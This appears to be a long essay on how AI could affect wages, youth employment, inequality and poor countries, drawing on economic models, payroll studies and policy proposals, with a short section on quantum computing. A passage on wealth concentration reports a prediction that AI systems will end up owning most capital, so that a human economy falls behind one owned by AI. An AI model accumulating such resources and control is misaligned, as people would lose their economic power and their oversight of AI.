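The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard theory in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks and assume that firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

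Suppose a country's output requires 100 tasks, firms spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60% of national income, which is the labour share. Average pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Three things can change it:

- *Displacement.* Machines take over ten of the tasks, and the labour share falls to 50%.
- *Higher output.* Cheaper production lets people buy more, so firms need more of the work that people still do. If output per worker rises by 20%, pay is back where it started, because 50% of 120 is 60.
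- *Reinstatement.* Firms create 25 new tasks that only people can do. People now do 75 tasks out of 125, and the labour share returns to 60%.

Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". A self-service checkout takes over the cashier's task but barely lowers the price of food, so it displaces workers without creating much demand for them elsewhere.

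The two economists estimated how the balance has changed in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and new tasks raised it by almost as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of it. New tasks have still been important over the long run. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

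The new work often appears in new firms. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million on balance. Esposito and Zhang point out that official payroll data record cuts at existing firms promptly and jobs at new firms late, so the data can overstate displacement for years. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models, so they have some interest in a reassuring answer, but their point about timing rests on public Census data.

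### What an hour of work is worth once AI can do it

Suppose a person earns $30 for a task that takes an hour, and AI can do it equally well for $3 of computing. Firms that use AI can undercut those that don't, and a person who wants to keep doing the task for pay has to accept close to $3. Contracts, habit and customers who prefer a person can delay this, but competition keeps pushing pay towards the cost of the computing.

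AI's work usually needs checking, which raises the ceiling on wages. In Esposito and Zhang's version of the rule, a firm switches to AI when computing plus human review costs less than doing the task by hand. If an hour-long task needs ten minutes of review, the AI method costs $3 for computing plus a sixth of the reviewer's hourly pay. At $30 an hour that comes to $8, so the firm switches. If reviewers earned the same as everyone else, a person competing with AI could then ask for at most $3.60 an hour, because $3 plus a sixth of $3.60 is $3.60. If only experts could do the review and they still earned $30 an hour, the ceiling would be $8.

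A full-time worker earning $3.60 an hour would make $7,200 in a 2,000-hour year, less than half the US poverty line for someone living alone. AI would also lower the prices of many things, but probably not the price of land for housing.

The price of computing can also rise. Suppose AI becomes able to do far more work than the world's chips can handle, and drug companies will pay $25 for the computing that the task uses. Automating the task then costs $25, and a person can charge nearly that much to do it. Scarce computing therefore protects wages, but less so as companies build more chips or software improves. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency, which an intelligence explosion might bring, would cut the computing cost of the task from $3 to a third of a cent, unless demand for computing rose just as fast.

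The ceiling applies to individual tasks, not whole jobs. If AI can do only one of a nurse's ten tasks, the hospital may want more nurses because each can look after more patients. Pay collapses across the economy only if AI can do nearly all the work people could switch to.

### What an intelligence explosion would change

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers displaced by automation recover by moving into new tasks. AI that could do anything a person can do would also do the new tasks, so workers would no longer recover this way. Progress fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion could also automate old tasks faster than the economy could adjust.

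In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation could affect wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do more complex ones as technology advances. In one scenario, there are always enough harder tasks left for people, and wages can rise forever. In two other scenarios, human abilities have a limit. Machines reach it after 20 years in the baseline case and after five in the aggressive one, and wages collapse in both.

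Wages can fall well before machines can do everything, because they depend on how fast automation spreads to new tasks compared with how fast machines are built. While only a few tasks are automatable, each new machine makes people's remaining work more valuable. If automation gets far ahead of machine building, workers crowd into the few tasks left. Some then have to go back to tasks that machines can already do, where an hour of their work earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. If AI also speeds up technological progress in general, everyone's income could rise, including wages. But if growth runs into a shortage of something that nobody can make more of, such as land or certain minerals, its owners take much of the gain and wages fall further.

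Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the economy after general AI has arrived. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work that the economy could do without. As computing expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero even if pay does not fall. If pay stayed the same while the economy grew a hundredfold, that share would go from 60% to 0.6%.

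Restrepo's result is less bleak than a collapse in wages, and a simple argument supports it. If people could always trade among themselves and produce what they produce today, they would have no reason to accept less than that from anyone else, so competition would keep their total pay from falling below its present level. But they need land, energy and machines to do this. If AI's owners can pay more for these, people can no longer afford to produce on their own, and their total pay can fall below that level. Korinek and Suh's result on scarce resources shows the same danger, so steel, farmland and electricity matter to office workers' pay too.

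| Assumption | Wages tend to rise or hold | Wages tend to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Work that only people can do | There is always more of it | AI can do all of it |
| Speed | Firms build machines as fast as AI learns new tasks | AI learns tasks much faster than firms build machines |
| Computing | Scarce and expensive | Plentiful and cheap |
| Land and energy | Supply keeps up with growth | Owners of scarce resources take the gains |
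| Customers | Many will pay extra for a person | Few care who does the work |

Physical work would probably be automated later than office work, since software can spread in days and robots have to be built. According to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), robots controlled by sufficiently general AI could automate all physical labour. Until robots could do their jobs, electricians and carers might earn more as a richer economy increased demand for their services, or less if millions of former office workers retrained to compete with them.

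### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared changes in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

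There was no sign of widespread job losses at these firms. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

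Firms mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an assistant. A possible explanation is that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through experience.

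The 21 October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the same payroll data, still showed a deepening decline in employment for young workers in exposed jobs, and a weaker form of the pattern among workers up to age 34. Employment of young women in the most exposed jobs has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, against 2.5% for young men, though young women have also done worse than young men in less exposed jobs.

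Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halved that difference. This may mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI mainly replaces what graduates know. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in a large government survey, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the work, attributes part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

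### Remote work and other explanations

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. Fortune (2026) reports that this share has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in each of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from these countries, covering 2017 to 2025. They argue that beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that work remotely prefer experienced people.

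The jobs that people can do at home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, so it is hard to separate the effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Taken alone, either measure predicts that by 2025 the junior share of hires fell about five percentage points more in occupations that rank high on it than in those that rank low. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly vanished. They also found that firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

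Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried the same test on payroll data, and allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They think their result differs from Lambert and Schindler's because that study used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

Remote work is the more likely cause of the early part of the decline, judging by the timing. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford researchers also say that the declines before 2024 probably had causes other than AI. Remote work explains the later part less well, because the gap kept widening into 2026 and was largest where people use AI to replace tasks. Deming suggests that the two are connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into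 separate digital tasks that AI could then take over. If so, firms cut some junior jobs because of remote work and others because of AI, but neither study can show how many of each. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

AI may not be the only reason unemployment has risen among recent graduates. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) notes that they were at school or university during the pandemic and may have learned less. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young workers without degrees, although they are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

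### Graduates in the summer of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August to test whether AI had hurt the graduates of 2026, who had used ChatGPT for nearly all of their time at university. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. According to InfoCom, the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, higher than the year before but within its usual range.

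These findings are more compatible than they look. A graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a shop counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the payroll data for programmers. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. The survey also includes fairly few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a moderate effect, but it is good evidence against a sudden collapse.

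Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that recent graduates' job prospects were worsening relative to other workers' years before firms adopted AI. In June 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced workers. Rost and Stephany then asked a random half of the managers to imagine routine work and the other half to imagine work that needs judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Managers' stated plans are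 weaker evidence than their actual decisions. Rost and Stephany also cite a study of 110 economies by Ando and others, which found that advertisements for exposed jobs declined after ChatGPT's release, with no significant difference between junior and senior posts.

### How many firms use AI, and what they get from it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to Employ America. In 2026 the figure rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Bureau had widened its question in the meantime to cover AI use in any business function, so part of the increase since 2023 comes from the wording. Most firms still do not use AI, so it is unsurprising that effects on total employment are hard to find.

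People who use AI often do much more of one task without a similar rise in final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks, and these steps limit how quickly software can be released. As a rough calculation, if coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30% when coding is a little over a third of the work. The gap between the two figures therefore need not mean that programmers wasted time.

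These results matter for the task model because displacement depends on what AI can do, while the higher output that brings workers back depends on what reaches customers. If firms stop hiring junior programmers because AI makes code cheap, but customers get little more software, AI in that industry is for now more like the self-service checkout than the electric motor.

### Why present data cannot settle the question

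Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. Later that year, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast, as Jacobs reported in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*. Their finding is good evidence about 2025 but little evidence for or against Amodei's forecast, which concerns AI that did not yet exist.

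In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, an improvement in AI that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and then recover. The sudden loss is larger because existing businesses need time to expand and new ones need time to find customers. Esposito and Zhang found no link between exposure to AI and firms' hiring or job cuts in data up to early 2026. They acknowledge that their model predicts this result for slow adoption, but that the same result would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

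In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages rise with automation before they collapse, so rising wages in a country would not rule out a collapse soon afterward. The studies of employment also measure the effects of models that firms had already adopted, which are older and weaker than those inside AI companies.

### Speed, retraining and public budgets

An occupation can shrink slowly without anyone being dismissed. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year, so not replacing them shrinks the occupation by 20% in eight years. Young people lose out, since they would have filled those jobs, and the payroll data show much the same pattern today. If the occupation has to shrink by 20% in one year, firms must dismiss most of the 20%, including many people in mid-career with mortgages and skills that employers no longer need.

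Retraining depends on knowing which skills will still be wanted. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during a two-year course, and AI could learn to do the work a student is training for before the course ends. Employers also need experienced workers, and Rost and Stephany ask how firms will get them if AI does the tasks through which beginners used to learn. A firm can save money by not training anyone and leave that cost to its competitors.

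Governments would lose revenue just as they needed to spend more. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from pay. If unemployment rose by ten points, or about 17 million people, and each had earned $60,000 and paid a quarter of it in tax, the government would lose about $255 billion a year. Paying each of them $20,000 in benefits would cost another $340 billion. The total, nearly $600 billion, is about a third of the 2025 federal deficit. A government could borrow that much for a few years, but unemployment benefits are designed for people between jobs and do not suit people whose occupations have disappeared.

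### Quantum computing and jobs

Hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause large job losses, and replacing vulnerable encryption should create work for some years. An attack that broke digital signatures could stop a business from trading and cost jobs, but those losses would not come from automation.

### What governments could do

Wage insurance tops up the income of people who take a worse-paid job after losing a better one. An American programme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The payments encourage people to take a new job soon. Wage insurance works for any cause of job loss, so governments can introduce it before settling the dispute over remote work. It does not help people who cannot find another job.

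A tax on AI computing would raise the ceiling that competition from AI puts on wages. If AI could do a task for $3, a $2 tax would let a person compete at up to $5. But customers would pay more, useful services would spread more slowly, and firms could move their computing to a country without the tax. Such a tax also makes little sense where AI helps workers instead of replacing them, and tax officials could not easily tell the difference.

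A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the country's output. Critics fear that people would work less. In a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

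Both objections are strong today but would weaken after an intelligence explosion. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost about 1% of it, and a small fall in working hours would matter little if the economy no longer needed those hours. A better objection then would be that people with no other income would depend entirely on whoever controls the payments. A government can cut a benefit more easily than an employer can do without its workers. The government would also need to be able to tax the gains, wherever the companies making those gains are based.

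If income moves from workers to the owners of chips, software and robots, everyone could be given a share of this capital. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that this had no effect on overall employment. Shared ownership is a hedge because it pays most if AI lowers wages, and people still have their wages if AI falls short of expectations. People might also defend their property more successfully than a government benefit.

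The difficulty is getting the shares. At a yearly return of 4%, an annual dividend of $12,000 requires $300,000 of capital per person. Covering every American adult would take about $80 trillion, around two and a half times the country's annual output. A government would have to buy the shares, take them as tax, or accept them in return for public help such as land and electricity for data centres. It would do best to start before investors are sure that AI will replace most workers, because after that share prices would already reflect the shares' full value.

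## Inequality within and between countries

AI could make pay more equal while making total incomes less equal, because pay is only one source of income. Pay inequality is the gap between what workers earn. Ownership inequality is the gap in what people own, such as shares, land and machines, and so in the profits, rent and interest they receive. Inequality between countries is the gap in their average incomes.

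If an AI assistant lets the newest staff at a call centre in Manila answer questions almost as well as the best, the two groups' pay moves closer together. If the company then needs only half as many people, it spends less on wages and keeps more as profit, so its owners gain relative to its staff. If the owners and the AI supplier are American, the income gap between the Philippines and the United States also widens.

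Similarly, Emma Rockall and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in a 2025 model that AI could narrow pay gaps by displacing highly paid workers but still widen wealth gaps, because those workers own more capital and gain from its higher returns.

### What a larger capital share does to incomes

A country's income is divided between workers, who receive the labour share, and the owners of capital, who receive the capital share. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, including buildings, machines, chips and software. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, though it has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming.

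If the richest tenth of a country's people own 70% of its capital and earn 35% of all wages, and capital receives 40% of national income, they receive 28% of national income from capital (70% of 40%) and 21% from wages (35% of 60%), or 49% in total. If capital's share rises to 80% and nothing else changes, they receive 56% from capital and 7% from wages, or 63% in total.

Now suppose AI also makes pay more equal, so that the richest tenth earns only 25% of wages.

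| Share of income that goes to the richest tenth | Capital's share is 40% | Capital's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth earns 35% of wages | 49% | 63% |
| Richest tenth earns 25% of wages | 43% | 61% |

More equal pay lowers the richest tenth's share of income by six percentage points when capital's share is 40%, but by only two points when it is 80%, because so little income then comes from pay.

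In the first row, everyone else's share falls from 51% to 37%. Their income would stay the same if national income grew by 38%, and would be 45% higher if national income doubled.

### Why AI could raise capital's share

As capital has accumulated, its owners have not usually received a larger share of income. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers. Once every worker has one, another adds little, so owners earn less from each hammer and workers' labor becomes more valuable.

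Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share changes in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker. Suppose capital's share starts at 40% and capital per worker grows tenfold, with technology unchanged.

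| σ | Capital's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 68% |

Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income did not collapse as machines accumulated, because inventors kept finding ways to save labour. But those machines needed people to run them. If AI and robots could run, repair and build other machines, extra capital would stay useful without extra workers, and σ could rise above 1.

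The effect on inequality then depends largely on whether any essential work remains that only people can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares several cases. If AI stays a tool, or automates only some essential tasks, the remaining human work becomes scarce and well paid, and inequality rises for a while before falling back towards its old level. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. Even the owners of AI software receive only a tiny share, because software is cheap to copy, unlike the hardware it runs on.

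Inequality would extend to the robots people use in everyday life. Perlo and colleagues expect that a rich businesswoman could buy a fleet of humanoid robots, while people without savings would have to rent theirs.

### Would wealth keep concentrating?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or redistribution interrupt the process, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital meant lower returns and higher wages, but will probably be right once AI can replace labour.

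The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow further because some kinds of wealth would gain more value than others. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house is of little use to an automated economy. Companies would gain much more. Among American households, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%, which puts the Gini coefficient for shares at about 0.9 or higher. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

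The gap could then widen by itself. Many of the fastest-growing firms stay private, so only large investors can buy in, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If one family earns 8% a year, another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes quadruples in 50 years. Today new entrepreneurs overtake families with old fortunes. If AI systems started the new companies instead, the gains would go to the systems' owners, who would hold that position through inheritance. The two writers conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme.

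In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but denies that it has to reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow without limit. Investors keep adding machines only while one more machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want 3%, every new machine must return 33% a year, however many already exist. Once returns drop below that, investors stop adding machines, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

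This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but inequality could still rise a lot even if it is right. In the worked example, the richest tenth gains 14 points as capital's share goes from 40% to 80%, and another seven if it reaches 100%. Two thirds of the increase happens before the point where Albrecht thinks the process might stop.

His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on 4% a year after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, a machine has to earn 8% before tax, and investors stop building machines that earn less. Workers then have fewer machines, produce less and earn less, so part of the tax falls on them. A worldwide tax would stop owners moving their money abroad, but it could not make them save. The argument relies on workers still earning wages, so it matters most during the transition and less as labour's share of income shrinks. Trammell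 and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but they think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin, who points out that a government could tax consumption or land instead. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving, but ownership would continue to become more concentrated. A land tax would not slow growth either, because people cannot respond by producing less land. But income from natural resources is only about 5% of the world's income, which limits how much a tax on them could raise.

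The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that people will go on owning the capital. A reader's comment under the original essay predicts that AI systems will end up with most of it, because they would know best which new kinds to buy. Growiec and colleagues find that in this case inequality among people might fall, with a stagnant human economy continuing beside a booming one owned by AI. The lower inequality would not be good news, because people would all be falling behind the AI economy.

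### Would governments still look after their citizens?

Trammell and Patel think that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should get easier after full automation because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine doubt that governments would want to redistribute.

One argument starts with how most governments get their money. They tax workers and firms, so they gain when citizens become more productive, which gives them a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. If AI did the work, most revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Spending on citizens would no longer raise revenue, so governments would cut it.

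*The Intelligence Curse* compares the effects of AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The series predicts that the AI version will be worse, because an oil state still needs some workers and its oil eventually runs out.

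Their own evidence is more mixed than the name suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s on. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler did not neglect his people, though he had the same financial reason to do so as Equatorial Guinea's.

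Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and *The Intelligence Curse* cites research in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the damage that oil discoveries did elsewhere. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil analogy less carefully, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

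Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who pay little tax. Pensioners get money and health care because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. So the argument is strongest for countries whose rulers do not need votes. For democracies, it depends on whether elections would still constrain the government if the state needed neither workers nor soldiers, which is a question about the seizure of power.

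Under this theory, a large rise in the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes would be a warning sign. That share was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If taxes on AI firms pushed it towards oil's share in Norway, or its 75% share in Saudi Arabia, governments would be starting to depend on a few companies instead of their citizens.

### Does AI help less skilled workers most?

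Several experiments suggest that AI narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers in the same job, at least for now. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained about twice that, while the best barely sped up and the quality of their work slipped a little. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and got better marks, and the gap between weak and strong writers shrank.

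In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice widened the gap between them instead of narrowing it. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave the owners an AI mentor. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners, who had asked about harder problems, did about 8% worse. AI seems to narrow gaps when it supplies the answer to a well-defined task, and may widen them when users have to judge which advice to follow.

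These studies compare people who already have the work. An AI assistant can help a junior agent catch up with a senior one and also lead the company to hire fewer juniors. The American payroll data on young workers may already show this drop in hiring.

The equalising effect of AI assistants would probably not protect anyone's income under full automation. An assistant closes the gap between experts and novices by doing the part of the job that experts used to do better. If it did the whole job, neither would add anything, so their pay would be equal but capped by the price of computing. Before full automation, pay could become less equal again. Growiec and colleagues expect workers whose tasks are essential and hard to automate to earn much more than those whose tasks AI can do fully.

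### Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they had a lot of underused labour that imported machines and methods made productive. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would end this catch-up. A fully automated factory gains nothing from cheap labour, so each country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. But natural resources earn too little of the world's income to replace wages, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, about half in South Africa.

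Countries that sell office work abroad could be affected much earlier. If a customer's call costs $10 to answer in Ohio and $3 in Manila, the work goes to Manila. If AI answers it for $1, the work leaves both places, but the American company saves money and the Philippines loses an export. About 1.8 million Filipinos work in this industry.

In other respects poor countries are less exposed. The IMF estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries, 40% in middle-income ones and 26% in the poorest, where more people farm or trade in markets. These effects include benefits, so low exposure also means less to gain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from similar estimates and adds that poorer countries have less of the infrastructure they would need to benefit. An IMF working paper of April 2025 projects that AI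 would add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in low-income ones, and that better preparation would narrow this gap but not close it.

*The Next Great Divergence*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in December 2025, warns that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. The UNDP's *Human Development Report* earlier that year found that the gap between the most and least developed countries had widened for four years in a row. AI can hardly have caused this, since few businesses were using it for most of the period, but it is arriving when poor countries are already falling behind.

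Computing capacity is very unevenly spread. Researchers working with Epoch AI listed 500 large AI computers as of March 2025 and found that the United States had 75% of their total computing power and China had 15%. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's total and may miss Chinese machines. Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries, the *New York Times* reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

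The location of data centres can be a poor guide to which countries benefit from AI. A Gulf state that hosts one earns rent, income from electricity sales and perhaps some tax, but most of the profit goes to the owner. A programmer in Nairobi can use a data centre in Virginia for a few dollars. Microsoft estimated that about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about one in seven elsewhere. This gap is much smaller than the gap in computing power.

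Access to AI can bring large benefits. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school pupils who spent six weeks in after-school English lessons with an AI tutor learned about as much as they normally would in a year and a half or more. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain came from the added teaching time. Poor countries could therefore become better off through AI while their income gap with rich countries kept widening, because the gap depends on who owns the systems and collects the profit.

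### The quantum divide

The quantum divide is the gap between those who have quantum technology and those who do not, but having it can mean several things. A country may build quantum computers, use other people's over the internet, or only need protection from anyone who could use one to break its encryption.

Most of the leading quantum computers belong to American companies, such as IBM, Google, Quantinuum and IonQ, and to Chinese laboratories and firms. Europe has smaller makers, including IQM in Finland and Pasqal in France. IBM has also installed machines in Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Spain. Few if any of the leading ones are in Africa or Latin America. Developing quantum computers takes so much capital that Meckel and colleagues fear a winner-takes-all market.

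Cloud access partly reduces the gap between countries with quantum computers and those without. IBM has let people run programs on its machines over the internet since 2016, with a small free allowance, and China's Origin Quantum opened a 72-qubit machine to foreign users in 2024. Students can learn on these machines wherever they live. Quantum computers have little commercial use today, so a country without one loses little income. If they became valuable, for instance in designing drugs, their owners would set the price and choose the customers. The United States has required licences to export advanced quantum computers since 2024. A government could extend such rules to remote use, and would be very unlikely to rent out a machine that could decrypt its rivals' messages.

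Protection against quantum attacks is much easier to share. NIST's post-quantum standards are free to read and use, and OpenSSL, a free program that secures a large part of the web, has included them since April 2025. A phone or browser in Malawi can get the same encryption as one in Boston if it still receives updates, though many older phones do not.

The expensive part of switching to quantum-resistant encryption is replacing old equipment, such as smart cards, card readers and industrial controllers. The US government estimates that the switch will cost $7.1 billion for its priority systems, which is about $21 per American, or roughly 0.1% of a year's federal spending. A poor country has far fewer systems to replace but pays world prices for them. If its government spent $150 per person a year and the switch cost $5 per person, it would take more than 3% of a year's budget.

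The United States, China, Britain and the larger European states can therefore afford the change, as can small, rich and highly digital countries such as Estonia and Singapore, which may finish sooner. Middle-income countries with national identity cards and big banking networks can probably afford it if they replace equipment only as it wears out, but this leaves them exposed for longer. The poorest countries will depend on suppliers and donors. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Even in the United States, most major agencies reported a lack of expertise, and Malawi's government has to compete for the same engineers.

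Quantum technology could plausibly widen inequality, but its effect is likely to be much smaller than AI's. Uneven upgrades to encryption are the more immediate problem, because they could leave poorer states open to spying and fraud even if quantum computers never generate much wealth.

### Taxes, public funds and shared computing

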